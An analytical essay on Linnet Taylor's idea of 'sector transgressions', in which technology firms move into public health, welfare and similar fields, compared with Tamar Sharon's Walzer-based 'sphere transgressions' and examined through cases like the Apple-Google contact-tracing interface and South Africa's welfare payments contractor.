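# Linnet Taylor and colleagues on "sector transgressions" by technology firms

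## Where the idea came from and what it means

A "sector transgression" occurs when a technology firm moves into a field that public bodies run or closely supervise, such as public health, welfare, education or humanitarian aid. Linnet Taylor, professor of international data governance at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, developed the idea with colleagues while studying technology companies' conduct during the COVID-19 pandemic, and they published a book about it, *Transgressive Tech*, in May 2026. They argue that a firm can end up running something the public depends on without taking on the duties that bind a hospital, a ministry or an aid agency, and that privacy law does little about this. This problem concerns them more than the misuse of personal data does.

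The work comes out of the Global Data Justice project, which Taylor leads at Tilburg with a grant from the European Research Council. Three other researchers regularly appear on its publications: Aaron Martin, who studies technology policy and is now at the University of Virginia; Siddharth Peter de Souza, who works on law and technology and is now at Warwick; and Joan López Solano, a doctoral researcher at Tilburg who studies data systems in social security and migration. "Data justice" means fairness in how digital data makes people visible, represents them and affects how they are treated. The project's entry in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of the research it funds, lists three dimensions of freedom under that heading: visibility or invisibility in data, engagement with or disengagement from digital technology, and non-discrimination. Disengagement matters most here because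 Taylor's case against technology firms starts from people who cannot disengage.

### The pandemic as material

In the first months of the pandemic, Taylor, Sharma and colleagues collected 28 short dispatches for *Data Justice and COVID-19* (2020). The dispatches, most of them about a single country, described the role of data, technology and industry in the response. A second group of writers then received them and wrote nine commentaries. The editors asked contributors how the emergency was changing the relation between technology and authority, whether the trends were new or had only sped up, who was brokering them, and who was winning and losing.

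The editors argued that the technology sector, already rich and influential, had mobilised to "seize the opportunity". In *Global Data Justice and COVID-19*, a summary of the book, Sharma and Martin (2020) explained that policymakers looked to technology for a miracle because they were short of protective equipment, contact tracers and settled knowledge about the disease. The editors noted that in Britain, firms eagerly offered to fill the gap left by an underfunded health service.

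Two terms in the editors' introduction anticipate the later idea. "Function creep" means repurposing an existing system for a new task. Governments and vendors were using tools for tracking and predicting behaviour against the virus, often building on methods mobile network operators had developed for disease surveillance in poorer countries. "Market-making" means creating demand that a firm can then meet. The editors' example was the many contact-tracing apps, from which some developers stood to profit, and they connected it to the wider business of extracting value from the data people generate by using digital services.

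The collection is only suggestive evidence about firms, because it covers a few months, its editors sought out critical contributors, and much of it concerns states. Reviewers emphasized different parts of it. Masiero (2020), in *Book review of Data Justice and COVID-19*, put partnerships between governments and companies at the center of the book, with the question of who controls the data left open. The *Book review* from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) instead put the expansion of state surveillance first among the things the book documents. Function creep can also happen without a company, as when a police force uses a health database, so explaining why a firm's arrival should be a problem of its own required a further argument.

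### Taylor's argument about legitimacy

*Public Actors Without Public Values* (Taylor, 2021) begins by separating the public sector from the public sphere. The public sector consists of institutions that act mostly under the auspices of government. The public sphere is the space where an action can affect most or all of a population, and where people can see it as political and respond to it together. A company can act in the public sphere without belonging to the public sector, and it then escapes most of the rules that restrain public power, because those rules apply to the public sector.

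According to Taylor, firms reach this position in three ways. The simplest is contracting, in which a company builds a capacity that the state lacks and the state hires it. In the second, a company gains reach independently of government because so many people use its products. Taylor's examples include the software that Apple and Google released in 2020 to support contact-tracing apps, and Libra, the digital currency that Facebook proposed in 2019. In the third, a hybrid, a government invites a firm into public space and then declines to regulate what it does there. In 2019, for example, the British government agreed that Amazon could use National Health Service material so that its Alexa devices could give health advice. Amazon may build products from the material and profit from them, while the health service receives no payment and keeps no control.

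Libra shows that governments can anticipate a firm's move into a new sector and push back, a point Taylor does not dwell on. France's finance minister objected that a private company was threatening the monetary sovereignty of states. Mass reach gives a firm an opening, but the independent route does not always lead to the same outcome.

Governments have hired private companies for a very long time, and a sceptic may ask what is new. Taylor's reply is that in an ordinary public-private partnership the firm works in a field it already knows. An engineering company builds a bridge; a software company builds a platform for online government services. In the newer pattern a firm takes a capacity that had nothing to do with the field, such as data processing or spare cloud storage, and repurposes it for a public task without the values, norms and skills of the people who already work there. (Taylor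 takes this last point from the philosopher Tamar Sharon.)

It is also less clear who is responsible. If a privatised railway runs late or dangerously, the minister who privatised it suffers politically, but no minister clearly answers for a service that a technology firm invented and nobody commissioned. Even where a contract exists, commercial secrecy can hide it. Taylor reports that when Frontex, the European Union's border agency, received a 2019 request for papers on a project to use big data for migration, it identified 28 documents and refused access to 27, saying it had to protect commercial interests.

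### Cash Paymaster Services

Taylor's central concept is domination, meaning power over people who depend on its holder and cannot check its arbitrary use. She takes its three features from the political theorist Frank Lovett: imbalance of power, dependency and arbitrariness. Her main case is Cash Paymaster Services, a subsidiary of the technology firm Net1, which distributed welfare grants electronically for the South African government. She relies on a 2018 case study by the researchers Foley and Swilling.

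The imbalance of power came from the company's technical capacity. It could make electronic transfers and verify people by their biometrics, which made it a monopoly provider, and the work gave it data on everyone it paid. These people were poor, and many were not used to digital systems or to English, the language of the service.

Both the grant recipients and the state depended on the contractor. Recipients could not refuse the contractor without giving up the grant, and the state had no other way to deliver the money. Taylor writes that a court challenge proved corrupt practices, but that the company kept its contract because a break would have interrupted payments to people who lived on them.

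In this tradition, arbitrary power means power that its holder can use without effective check. The company used data from its public task of paying grants to set up a private marketplace, where Net1's other subsidiaries sold products and services to grant recipients and took the money directly from their welfare accounts. Paying grants did not require any of this. The recipients could not stop it, and the firm remained in place even after losing in court.

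The case fits the three marks of domination well, and the company's hold on the state is the most telling part. It fits transgression less well. Cash Paymaster Services was a payments company hired to make payments, which by Taylor's own test looks like an ordinary partnership in a field the contractor knew. The transgression was in the marketplace, where a welfare contractor turned welfare recipients into customers. Domination and transgression can therefore occur separately, since a firm may dominate people within its own field or enter an unfamiliar one without holding power over anyone.

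One defence of the company was that recipients had agreed to its terms. Taylor responds with the philosopher Jean Hampton's distinction between two kinds of consent. People give "convention consent" when they cooperate with an authority because they see no reasonable alternative, even if they think it unjust, and "endorsement consent" when they cooperate because they judge it morally justified. A welfare claimant who accepts a company's terms in order to eat has given only convention consent. Taylor also cites American survey research by Draper and Turow, who found that people were more resigned to corporate data practices than content with them. This shows that use of a service is poor evidence of approval, but not what people would endorse if they had a choice. Taylor concedes that nobody yet knows what endorsement of a technology firm's public role would look like.

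### Thin and thick legitimacy

Taylor then turns to legitimacy, or whether an actor is entitled to exercise power over the public, as distinct from whether it is breaking any law. In the thin sense, a firm is legitimate if it keeps to its own mission and obeys the law. The British government defended the Amazon agreement in roughly these terms. In the thick sense, a firm that gains the ability to act on a whole population must meet the kind of demands people make of a state. Taylor would apply the thick standard to firms that categorise citizens for population-wide measures, affect basic rights on a large scale, or take over information policy in areas such as public health or policing.

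Taylor thinks existing checks fail here because government and consumer pressure weaken each other. Government acts against a company only when the company breaks the law. Consumers can punish a company only if they are its customers, so people it affects only as members of society cannot take their business elsewhere. She therefore adapts five questions that the British politician Tony Benn used to ask powerful people. She would ask a firm how its technology affects people at scale, whether a stated purpose limits what it does, whether it is accountable for its large-scale effects, whether the public can see and contest its contracts, and whether its involvement will end.

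Taylor replies to three objections, with uneven success. She grants that the approach has little to offer citizens of states whose governments don't care about legitimacy. She answers those who prefer individual consent as the safeguard with the argument from Hampton, which is strong where people cannot refuse and weaker where they really can. She answers the claim that companies must behave well to survive by saying that size, invisibility and shareholder pressure remove the incentive. This is plausible, but she asserts it more than she proves it.

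### From misalignment to infrastructure

The 2021 article contains the argument but not the term "sector transgression", which the group was using by May 2022. López, Martin and colleagues (2022) defined it in *Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?*, a report for the European Artificial Intelligence Fund on how technology firms expanded in Europe during the pandemic. A sector transgression is a company's involvement in a space where its own "business models, practices and ethics are misaligned with established actors". An observer can apply this definition to a case by identifying the space and those who already work in it, then comparing their business models, practices and ethics with the company's.

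The group's current definition is more abstract. In *Why are sector transgressions so hard to govern?*, Taylor, Martin and colleagues (2023) call the phenomenon "a problem of infrastructural power with features of regulatory capture".

Infrastructural power is the influence a firm gains because others run their services on systems it controls. A firm can have this power without making threats or intending harm. Once a ministry keeps its records on a company's cloud, every later decision the company makes about price, design or whether to continue the service also affects the ministry's work. The 2022 report warns that technology firms can charge what they wish, or "make the functionality we rely on disappear by changing their business models", a passage the European AI Fund (2022) quotes in a review of its grants. The 2023 commentary describes this as a bargain in which governments accept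 economic and political dependence in return for the efficiency of very large systems.

Regulatory capture occurs when rules or regulators come to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. People use the phrase loosely, and Li (2023), in *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, observes that social scientists have struggled to identify empirically how capture arises and lasts. Taylor and her co-authors claim only "features" of it. They write that EU governments loosened controls on private provision of public services during the pandemic, that procurement and alliances became less transparent, and that public resistance to private takeover of public tasks weakened. Taylor's 2021 article gives pre-pandemic examples, such as an EU expert group on AI ethics in which, by her account, company representatives held most of the 52 seats.

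The hedge is sensible because the pattern differs from textbook capture, in which an industry wins over the agency that regulates it. A cloud provider entering health care may have no health regulator to win over. Instead, the government, as buyer and rule-maker, accommodates the firm. But loosened rules alone are weak evidence of capture. Governments relax many rules in an emergency for their own reasons, so a claim of capture needs some sign that the firms' interests, and not only the virus, explain the change.

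In the opening chapter of *Transgressive Tech*, Taylor and Martin return to the definition. They wrote the chapter, "What is a 'sector transgression', and why should we care?", with de Souza, López Solano, Ouejdane Sabbah and Franklyn Ohai. The term had described Europe's experience of the pandemic in 2022 and 2023, and here they use it to introduce essays by writers from four continents, on subjects including health apps, farming, payments and border control. Not all the contributors have adopted it. One chapter title has "sphere transgression", Sharon's phrase, and another has "sphere transitions", so the book is more a set of related concerns than the application of a single test.

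### Trying the definition on hard cases

Suppose a software company has supplied a ministry's benefits system for twenty years. Under the 2022 wording it hardly counts as a transgressor, because it is an established actor and Taylor's 2021 article places software firms that build platforms for government among the ordinary partnerships. It might well count under the 2023 wording, which does not require a firm to have moved from another sector. The ministry cannot pay benefits without the system, and after twenty years officials may have started writing their tenders around it.

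The best fix is to read the two definitions together, using the 2022 wording to identify the cases and the 2023 wording to explain why they matter. On this reading, the old supplier does not commit a transgression by being hard to replace, a problem economists call lock-in. It would commit one if it made a new move, such as using benefits records to score claimants for lenders.

If a sector transgression is defined as misalignment with established actors, the most successful transgressors will eventually stop counting as transgressors. A firm that enters a field and stays becomes an established actor, and its habits become the field's. Measuring a firm against the duties of the field, such as a doctor's duty to a patient or an official's duty to treat like cases alike, would avoid this problem, since those duties do not lapse when the established actors change. Taylor's contrast between a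 firm's capacities and a field's norms suggests this approach, though the 2022 wording refers only to "established actors".

A health ministry that writes its own contact-tracing app does not commit a sector transgression, because the 2022 definition requires a commercial actor and the 2023 commentary concerns private provision. The ministry may still do harm. If the police later searched the app's records, that would be function creep in the sense of the 2020 collection, even if no company were involved. The ministry can also own all of the app's code and still depend on a firm for it to work, because the app may run on a rented cloud and must run on phones whose operating systems belong to somebody else. The infrastructural half of the definition is relevant to that dependence, and the thing to examine is the firm's role in providing the infrastructure the app runs on.

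### Marda's objection

In the second chapter of *Transgressive Tech*, Vidushi Marda, who also wrote one of the commentaries in the 2020 collection, challenges the book's framing. She argues that a regulatory strategy should not centre on moments of transgression, because firms actively create demand in the public sector and invent new spaces around essential services that only technological innovation can then fill. In her view, the concentration of power that people noticed during the pandemic followed from structural shifts already under way in several countries of South and South-East Asia.

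Suppose a company persuades a welfare department that it needs a "real-time eligibility score" for every household. The score is new, so no profession produces it and no code of conduct governs it. When the company wins the contract, it crosses no visible line. The 2022 definition would be hard to apply, because it depends on whether the firm is out of step with the established actors in the space, and this space has none. Anyone watching for the moment of entry would also be too late, because the decisive step was persuading the department that it needed the score.

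Taylor and her colleagues can answer part of this criticism. López and colleagues state that some of the shifts they describe came before the pandemic, which then amplified them. The project has used the term "market-making" since 2020, and the 2023 commentary opens with the creation of new markets for public services. Infrastructural power is also a standing condition, so a definition based on it does not depend on identifying the moment a firm enters a new sector.

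The 2022 report responds less fully to the point about demand. It describes a "demand-side problem" in which the emergency opens the way to new privatisation and delegation, whereas Marda holds that firms manufacture the demand. If emergencies are to blame, governments need procurement rules that still apply in a crisis, but if firms are, somebody has to scrutinise lobbying, pilot projects and advice to ministries years before any tender appears.

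Taylor's 2021 article is more useful for invented spaces than either definition because its tests do not depend on there being incumbents. They can be applied to a household score even if nobody has done that job before. The score sorts citizens for purposes of government, claimants cannot refuse it, and one can ask who is accountable for its effects and whether it will ever end.

Treating transgressions as distinct moments still has a practical use. The 2022 report offers civil society groups a method of "naming, blaming and claiming", in which they identify an instance of a firm breaking a sector's norms, attribute responsibility, and seek redress through litigation, documentation or campaigns. Marda's account of a slow process may better describe how firms gain their place in public services, but such a process is much harder to sue over, because a court needs a defendant and a specific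 act.

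## How the idea relates to Tamar Sharon's "sphere transgressions"

Misalignment alone does not explain what is wrong with a technology company's arrival in public health, because a firm that works differently from the established actors may be an improvement on them. The philosopher Tamar Sharon offered an explanation in *Blind-sided by privacy?* (2020), two years before Taylor's group wrote of "sector transgressions". She calls such arrivals "sphere transgressions", building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's theory of justice.

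### Walzer's theory

In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), Walzer argues that different goods should be distributed by different principles, and that each principle comes from what the good means to the people who share it. *Sphere transgressions*, an editorial on Sharon's framework by Stevens, Kraaijeveld and Sharon (2024), gives his main examples. Medical care should be distributed according to need, jobs according to merit, money through free exchange, and political power according to people's ability to persuade their fellow citizens, who all count as equals. Each good, or cluster of related goods, marks out a sphere of social life.

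Walzer accepts a good deal of inequality within a sphere. The sick get more care than the healthy, and a successful trader becomes richer than an unsuccessful one. He objects to a "dominant good", whose owners can use it to "command a wide range of other goods" that people should receive on other grounds. Money is dominant if it buys political office, and political power is dominant if it gets ministers better medical care. Walzer wants to block these conversions, and he calls the spread of advantage from one sphere to the next "tyranny".

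Trappenburg (2025), in *Defending the Medical Sphere*, argues that the principle of care according to need survived the spread of markets between the 1980s and the early 2000s, but that professional norms, such as the rule against doctors advertising, did not. She concludes that spheres involve more than distribution. Sharon's argument depends on this wider reading, because a technology firm that enters medicine may change how doctors work and who makes the decisions without changing who gets treated.

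### The argument, premise by premise

Sharon adds a digital sphere to Walzer's list. Its good is digital products and the expertise to make them, and the principle for distributing them is a form of merit.

She then grants that the large technology firms earned their lead there. Stevens and colleagues qualify this in a note, adding that unlawful dealings with customers and purchases of small competitors also helped. They maintain only that one can see the firms' success as mainly due to merit, and that many people do. Sharon's argument depends little on this point, because a firm that gained its lead by cheating would have no better claim to influence over hospitals than one that competed fairly. The concession mainly lets her show that honest success can still lead to injustice.

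Her next premise is that the lead now gives these firms influence in other spheres. As health services, schools and ministries digitise, they come to want the firms' digital expertise, which becomes a dominant good. Early in the pandemic, for example, Verily, the life sciences company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, launched a website that asked people about their symptoms and directed them to drive-through testing. It began in California and covered 130 sites in 12 states by mid-2020. Verily soon merged it with Project Baseline, its existing scheme for collecting health data from volunteers. Sharon expected the website to steer users into clinical research, such as an antibody study that Verily had just announced.

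Her group records moves of this kind in the Sphere Transgression Watch, an open online database it launched in 2022. The 2024 editorial mentions education, farming, finance, law and several other fields, and includes firms such as Palantir and Huawei alongside the five American giants. Readers can use the database to see how far the firms have spread, but whether a particular move is unjust depends on Sharon's final premise.

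Sharon's premise is that technology firms' influence in other fields is illegitimate because it rests on the wrong qualification. Authority should come from epidemiological expertise in public health and from democratic accountability in politics. A firm that shapes either field because it is good at software lacks both the expertise and the accountability. Sharon expects such firms to crowd out specialist knowledge, make public services dependent on them, and set policies for which voters can't hold them accountable.

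Sharon applies the same reasoning to gifts. Technology companies donated much of what they contributed during the pandemic, and Google's former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, urged Americans to "be a little more grateful" to them. Sharon answers that gratitude has no place in a social contract, because a donor can withdraw charity at will. Her argument is close to Taylor's concern about power that nobody can check.

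Sharon's argument is weak where it infers illegitimate influence from usefulness. A company that makes hospital scanners also affects how doctors work, yet few people would expect it to have democratic credentials. Her argument is more convincing where a firm has taken a decision that belonged to somebody else, which is why her main example matters so much.

### The Apple–Google interface

In April 2020 Apple and Google announced software that would let iPhones and Android phones exchange signals for contact tracing. At first, people had to download an app that used it, but the firms planned to build the function into their operating systems later.

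A phone using the interface generated a random number, broadcast it over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and replaced it every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones stored the numbers they received. If someone tested positive and consented, their phone shared the numbers it had broadcast. Other phones compared these numbers with those they had stored and warned their owners of any match. Because the phones did the matching, no authority needed a list of who had met whom. Singapore and Australia instead used a centralised design, in which phones sent their records to a government database and officials worked out whom to alert.

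Many privacy experts were delighted. The firms had adopted most of the features of DP-3T, a protocol that European academics had designed to protect users. Marcel Salathé, one of those academics, called the interface a "no-brainer", and the European Data Protection Supervisor, an EU privacy watchdog, backed it at once. But Jaap-Henk Hoepman, a privacy researcher, argued that a tracing function inside the operating system was a dormant tool for mass surveillance, and that the firms could easily convert it to a centralised form.

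Taylor's 2021 article describes the interface differently. She writes that the firms' control of operating systems let them pass information about the location and contacts of almost all smartphone users to "anyone building an app". This does not match the design Sharon describes, in which the interface needed no location data, the record of encounters was a set of random numbers that stayed on each phone, and users had to opt in. "Anyone" is also doubtful, since by Sharon's account the two firms set the conditions under which apps could exist. Taylor could more safely have made Hoepman's point about what the owners of an operating system might do later.

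The error only slightly weakens Taylor's wider case about power and dependence. It doesn't affect Sharon's case, which doesn't require the firms to obtain any data. Sharon says that a sphere transgression can be perfectly privacy-friendly. She suspects that good privacy design makes transgressions easier, because it satisfies the critics who are most likely to object.

The firms gained control over a decision about public health. They would support only decentralised apps, but some public health officials had good reasons to want apps that used a central database. Some phones pick up Bluetooth signals from as far as 30 metres away, even through walls that would stop a virus. A human contact tracer, by contrast, asks what two people were doing together, where, and for how long. Officials who favoured a central database thought it would let them filter out meaningless contacts before sending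 warnings, since people who get too many false alarms stop paying attention. Choosing between the designs therefore meant weighing privacy against epidemiological usefulness, which governments and their health advisers would normally do.

French officials wanted a centralised app and asked Apple and Google for a workaround, but the companies replied that they would work only with decentralised technology. France went ahead anyway, and the press portrayed it as less concerned about privacy than the two companies. Latvia adopted the companies' interface, but one of its representatives still described the talks as running into "a Silicon Valley-built brick wall".

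These accounts come from officials who had lost an argument and were complaining about it in the press. Activists, academics and several EU bodies had also campaigned for decentralised apps, and Germany and Switzerland were among the countries that chose them, so the firms did not override everybody. France's persistence shows that a government could refuse, at the risk of an app that worked less well with most people's phones. Sharon's claim that the firms "determined" which path to take is right mainly about governments that wanted a central database and could not manage without the firms' support. But governments that agreed with the firms were hardly freer, since they would have met the same obstacle if they had changed their minds.

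### Objections to the sphere framework

The digital sphere may not exist. Software is used throughout medicine, schooling and politics, so it looks more like a layer across society than a separate area with its own good. Stevens and colleagues concede that they cannot settle whether the sphere exists, and defend the idea as a heuristic for noticing certain risks.

This defence is modest, but the argument may not need a stronger one. Sharon criticises firms for gaining authority in health and politics on grounds foreign to those spheres. Her criticism requires health and politics to have their own proper grounds for authority, but it does not matter whether the firms' advantage comes from a sphere, a layer or luck. A more serious form of the objection is that if medicine now depends on software, skill with software is partly a medical qualification, which makes it hard to say which part of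 a firm's influence is foreign. Sharon accepts that good digital contact tracing needs both epidemiologists and engineers, but she does not say how much authority the engineers should have.

A second difficulty is that public institutions often seek these firms out. In March 2020 the White House asked Facebook, Google, Microsoft and Amazon to join task force meetings, and the British government invited technology companies to present their offers. After Google promised free Wi-Fi hotspots for schoolchildren, California's governor said, "We need more Googles." Stevens and colleagues agree that public institutions' demand for these firms' services deserves as much scrutiny as the firms' supply of them. They also point to Stevens's interviews with medical researchers who use ResearchKit, Apple's software for running studies on iPhones. The researchers found their own ways of making do with the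 product, rather than simply welcoming or resisting it.

On Walzer's theory, an invitation does not remove the problem, just as a willing seller does not make it acceptable to buy a political office. An elected government's invitation does carry some democratic authority, however, so the White House meetings are a weaker example of transgression than the interface, which took some governments by surprise. But if Marda is right that firms create the demand, a government's decision to invite them is less independent than it seems.

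Sharon (2021), in *From hostile worlds to multiple spheres*, thinks it is too simple to say, as other critics do, that business is invading medicine and the border between them needs guarding. The sociologist Viviana Zelizer called this view the "hostile worlds" doctrine. People who defend technology firms' work in health seldom appeal to market values. Apple executives talk about giving patients control of medical information, and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, said the company made no money from ResearchKit. Verily offers help with managing data. Doctors and medical scientists with no stake in the companies often say similar things, so Sharon does not think these arguments can all be dismissed as a cover for profit.

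Sharon turns instead to the French sociologists Luc Boltanski and Laurent Thévenot, who describe several "orders of worth", or shared ideas of the common good that people use to justify their actions. A civic order values equality and participation, while an industrial order values efficiency and technical competence. Any of these orders can do harm when it becomes too strong in the wrong place. Making medicine more civic gives patients a voice, but it may weaken the doctor's older duty to watch over vulnerable people, or make sharing one's health data a moral obligation. Sharon thinks the spread of the industrial order is the most dangerous at present because technical expertise is making data companies indispensable in every field that digitises. That expertise can also give them a say in what medical researchers study. She notes that Alphabet's interest in Parkinson's disease coincided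 with Google co-founder Sergey Brin's discovery that he carries a hereditary form of it.

The revision explains how a firm can transgress on a project that earns it nothing. The evidence for it is thin, because Sharon relies on a selection of public statements and acknowledges that such statements do not reveal motives. The revision also makes the idea harder to apply, because Sharon now accepts that some crossings are beneficial, so calling something a transgression no longer settles whether anyone should stop it.

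### What Taylor's group borrowed

Taylor drew on Sharon's 2020 article within months. Besides the point about newcomers' missing norms and skills, Taylor's January 2021 article quotes Sharon's claim that an advantage that is legitimate in the digital sphere becomes illegitimate in health and politics. Influence went both ways, since Sharon had already cited the Tilburg group's collection on COVID-19 when she discussed the global reach of the firms' infrastructure.

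The 2023 commentary by Taylor and colleagues appeared in *Information, Communication & Society*, which also published the Sharon group's special issue on sphere transgressions. The issue's editorial, by Stevens and colleagues, introduces the commentary alongside eight articles. Stevens and colleagues write that the sphere framework inspired the notion of sector transgressions, which Taylor's group developed in its project report, evidently *Digital disruption or crisis capitalism?*. López Solano, a co-author of the commentary, also contributed one of the eight articles, on a French security company whose identification system Colombia's civil registry uses. Nearly all the contributors attended workshops at Radboud in June and November 2022. Taylor's group was already using the term "sector transgressions" by May of that year, so it cannot have come from the workshops.

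### Where the two ideas differ

Stevens and colleagues place Taylor's 2021 article among studies of infrastructural and platform power. They credit these studies with exposing public dependence on technology firms, but think the approach can miss how digitalisation changes a field even when nobody is making money from it. Any further comparison has to be inferred from what the two groups have written.

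A sector is a field with its own practitioners, rules and regulators, so it is fairly easy to identify. Identifying a sphere is harder because it requires an argument about what a good means and how people should share it. That argument is useful once a firm has settled into a field, because a principle such as care according to need still applies to the firm. But Walzer takes his principles from shared meanings, which can also change. Patients who have only known medicine through an app, for example, may come to expect something different from medicine.

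The two groups also differ on what makes a transgression wrong. Sharon objects to a firm converting an advantage into authority it has not earned. Taylor is more concerned about people and governments then depending on a firm that does not have to answer to them. If a health ministry wrote its own contact-tracing app, it would not be a sector transgression, but Sharon's worry about replacing human tracers' judgement with Bluetooth signals would still fully apply. Now suppose a hospital's doctors design a diagnostic system themselves, but it runs on one company's cloud and they cannot move it. Medical expertise is safe for the time being, but Taylor would still see the hospital's dependence on the company as a serious problem. Sharon would too, since she lists dependency among her risks, but it is less central to her explanation of the wrong.

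The state plays a larger part in Taylor's definition than in Sharon's. Taylor's group includes features of regulatory capture, so governments take part by loosening their own controls. Sharon treats the state as partly the injured party because firms encroach on its authority, although she adds that years of outsourcing and budget cuts led some governments to invite them in. Walzer's theory also recognizes that political power can itself be a dominant good, a danger that the term "sector transgression" leaves out. A government that used contact-tracing records to punish its opponents would commit a transgression in Walzer's sense even without a company's help.

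Sharon proposes using law, professional practice and oversight to set conditions that a firm must meet before it enters a sphere. Such conditions could have given epidemiologists a say in the interface's design before its release. Taylor puts more weight on controlling firms after they enter. She wants dedicated authorities to scrutinise firms that take on public functions by themselves, and to report regularly to the public. She also likes the Japanese practice of testing robots in special zones, where the government can call off an experiment that people reject. A government could adopt both Sharon's and Taylor's remedies.

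Neither idea covers every case the Tilburg group has collected. In *COVID-19, health tech, and sphere transgression in Ethiopia*, a chapter of Taylor and Martin's book, Yilma (2026) finds that neither "transgression" nor "transition", the word used in the chapter on Malaysia, quite fits. A few local technology companies took part in Ethiopia's pandemic response, but the health authorities relied mostly on technology from international aid agencies. No large technology firm had moved into the field, yet the measures escaped meaningful legal oversight.

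## Why existing regulation struggles with these moves

Hospitals and doctors work under sectoral regulation: rules, professional duties and oversight made for one field. They need licences and owe duties to patients, and a health regulator can stop them from practising. A technology company can store a hospital's records or analyse its waiting lists under a commercial contract, usually without a medical licence. If it handles patients' data, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) normally treats it as a "processor" that acts on the hospital's instructions, and the hospital keeps most of the responsibility. Neither the contract nor the GDPR makes anyone responsible for the hospital's growing dependence on the company.

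A company that uses data for its own purposes also faces an easier test than a public body. Taylor observes that the GDPR requires public authorities to have a basis in national law for using data, but does not specify what makes a company's "legitimate purpose" legitimate. She asks how people should judge Amazon if it began to shape public health care using public-sector data. Judging it as they would a government would mean asking which law authorised it to do so. Its business interests seem to her too weak a basis for that much power.

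Regulation struggles more when a service crosses borders. Taylor imagines a Syrian refugee in Lebanon who objects to how the UN's World Food Programme analyses data with Palantir, an American analytics firm. Because the programme has legal immunity and Palantir is abroad, the refugee would have to go through the Lebanese state, whose data protection law promotes commerce more than it protects people.

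### Privacy as an argument for entry

In their 2023 commentary, Taylor and colleagues name three features that make sector transgressions hard for civil society to resist. One is the "instrumentalisation" of privacy and data protection, in which compliance with privacy rules becomes a reason to let a firm into a new sector. A firm that shows it handles personal data lawfully, or handles none, satisfies the data protection authority and often campaigners too, and anyone who still objects has to find other grounds. Sharon had suspected the same effect with Apple and Google's contact-tracing software.

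The British government used a similar argument to defend its 2019 agreement with Amazon. Taylor describes the agreement as giving Amazon access to "National Health Service data", which may suggest patient records. But in her more detailed account, Amazon is allowed to use the health service's copyright content, data and materials and share them with other companies. The Department of Health withheld some clauses, saying that the public interest in the agreement was mostly about the sharing of personal data and that the missing clauses "cover unrelated commercial issues".

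If the department was right, the missing clauses would not have revealed a transfer of patient records. Taylor objects that the public still cannot question Amazon's right to profit from a service that taxpayers fund. The harm to patients is easy to overstate, since the health service already publishes medical advice free on its website, and people who ask Alexa about a rash are better off with good advice than bad. But the department treated privacy as the only thing the public needed to know about, when the terms of the deal were a public matter even if no patient's privacy was at risk.

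### Contracts the public cannot read

The department also said that publication might "prejudice the commercial interests of Amazon". Frontex gave a similar reason for refusing to release 27 of its 28 documents on big data for migration. The EU had invited companies to produce migration statistics from big data, and they responded with projects to track and predict migrants' movements, for eventual use by Frontex and other authorities. Frontex's transparency office said it could find no overriding public interest in releasing the documents.

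EU law on access to documents requires this weighing of interests, but it also requires agencies to release any part of a document that no exception covers. Companies do have secrets worth protecting, and fewer would bid for public work if their rivals could read their prices and methods. That would justify removing those details, but it hardly justifies hiding what a project is for or who will use the results.

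Neither refusal proves that the papers contained anything improper, but both show how confidentiality can defeat the other safeguards, because migrants cannot contest a forecasting project if they don't know what it forecasts. Taylor contrasts the British position with a 2016 French law that created a category of "data of general interest", which firms must open to public use in return for compensation. French lawmakers thus recognised that data can concern the public even when it isn't personal.

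### Controls loosened in an emergency

The second obstacle Taylor and colleagues identify is that governments made transgressions legal by reducing regulatory controls. Campaigners can't easily sue over a firm's entry into a sector if the government has already relaxed the rule that would have prevented it.

Under a 2014 European procurement directive, for example, public authorities normally advertise large contracts and let companies compete for them, but they may negotiate directly with a supplier when they face extreme urgency they could not have foreseen. In April 2020 the European Commission told public buyers that they could use this exception for pandemic purchases, without advertising, minimum time limits or a minimum number of bidders. The Commission's examples of urgent needs included IT infrastructure as well as masks and ventilators.

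The Commission left the control in place but encouraged buyers to use an exception that lawmakers had already written. Few people would have wanted a ministry to spend months tendering for ventilators. But unlike masks, which a hospital uses up, a data platform stays in use after the emergency, and staff rely on it more each month. The authority can hold a proper competition later, but by then the first supplier has the data and the trained users. Taylor gives a more extreme example from China, where tools developed through the state's work with mobile network operators in 2020 quickly became part of everyday government.

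### Cheap infrastructure

The third obstacle is that governments like cheap and efficient infrastructure. Taylor writes that the commercial cloud began with computing capacity that firms did not need for their own operations. A company that already owns huge server farms can offer storage for less than a ministry would spend on building its own. The ministry saves money immediately, which appeals to officials who have to balance this year's budget. The problems of dependence come later, when the ministry's staff know only one system and moving the records would interrupt a service.

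Taylor cites a 2019 investigation by the American activist group Mijente, which counted companies' federal authorisations to hold US government data. Amazon Web Services had 204 and Microsoft 150, while Salesforce had 31 and Google 27. Two firms appear to dominate, but these counts don't measure spending or how hard it would be for the government to switch providers.

The South African welfare contract is better evidence of dependence, because the government kept the contractor even after a court found against it. Taylor draws a parallel with Aadhaar, India's population database, which the Supreme Court left in place despite its potential for exploitation. The parallel is weaker than she suggests, because Aadhaar is a government programme and the same 2018 judgment struck down a provision that let private companies use it to verify people. It may be easier to remove firms from a system that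 the state runs.

Dependence can also make a government less willing to regulate. *The Eurostack of digital health cybersecurity*, a perspective paper on European health systems, warns that the United States threatens tariffs against countries that try to regulate American technology firms. Governments may not know how exposed they are. *Understanding Digital Sovereignty in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* points out that many dependencies on large foreign providers are hard to see and therefore hard to measure.

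### Sharon and Gellert on the EU's digital laws

In a 2023 article, Sharon and Raphaël Gellert asked whether the EU's newer digital laws would do better. The University of Amsterdam's Institute for Information Law, where Sharon presented the article that November, summarises it in *Regulating Big Tech expansionism?* (2023). Sharon and Gellert think the laws neglect three risks: that the public sector gets too little in return for what it gives a firm, that the firm reshapes the sector to suit itself, and that the public comes to depend on the firm for basic goods. The Amazon agreement illustrates the first risk. The "Reference School" certificates that Google gives to schools for outstanding use of its products, which Stevens and colleagues mention, illustrate the second.

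Sharon and Gellert attribute the neglect to what the laws are designed to protect. Much of the EU's strategy concerns data protection, but firms can enter a field without handling personal data. The strategy also concentrates on political and civil rights, although social and economic rights may be in more danger. It also promotes fair markets, although health and education are not markets in need of fairer competition.

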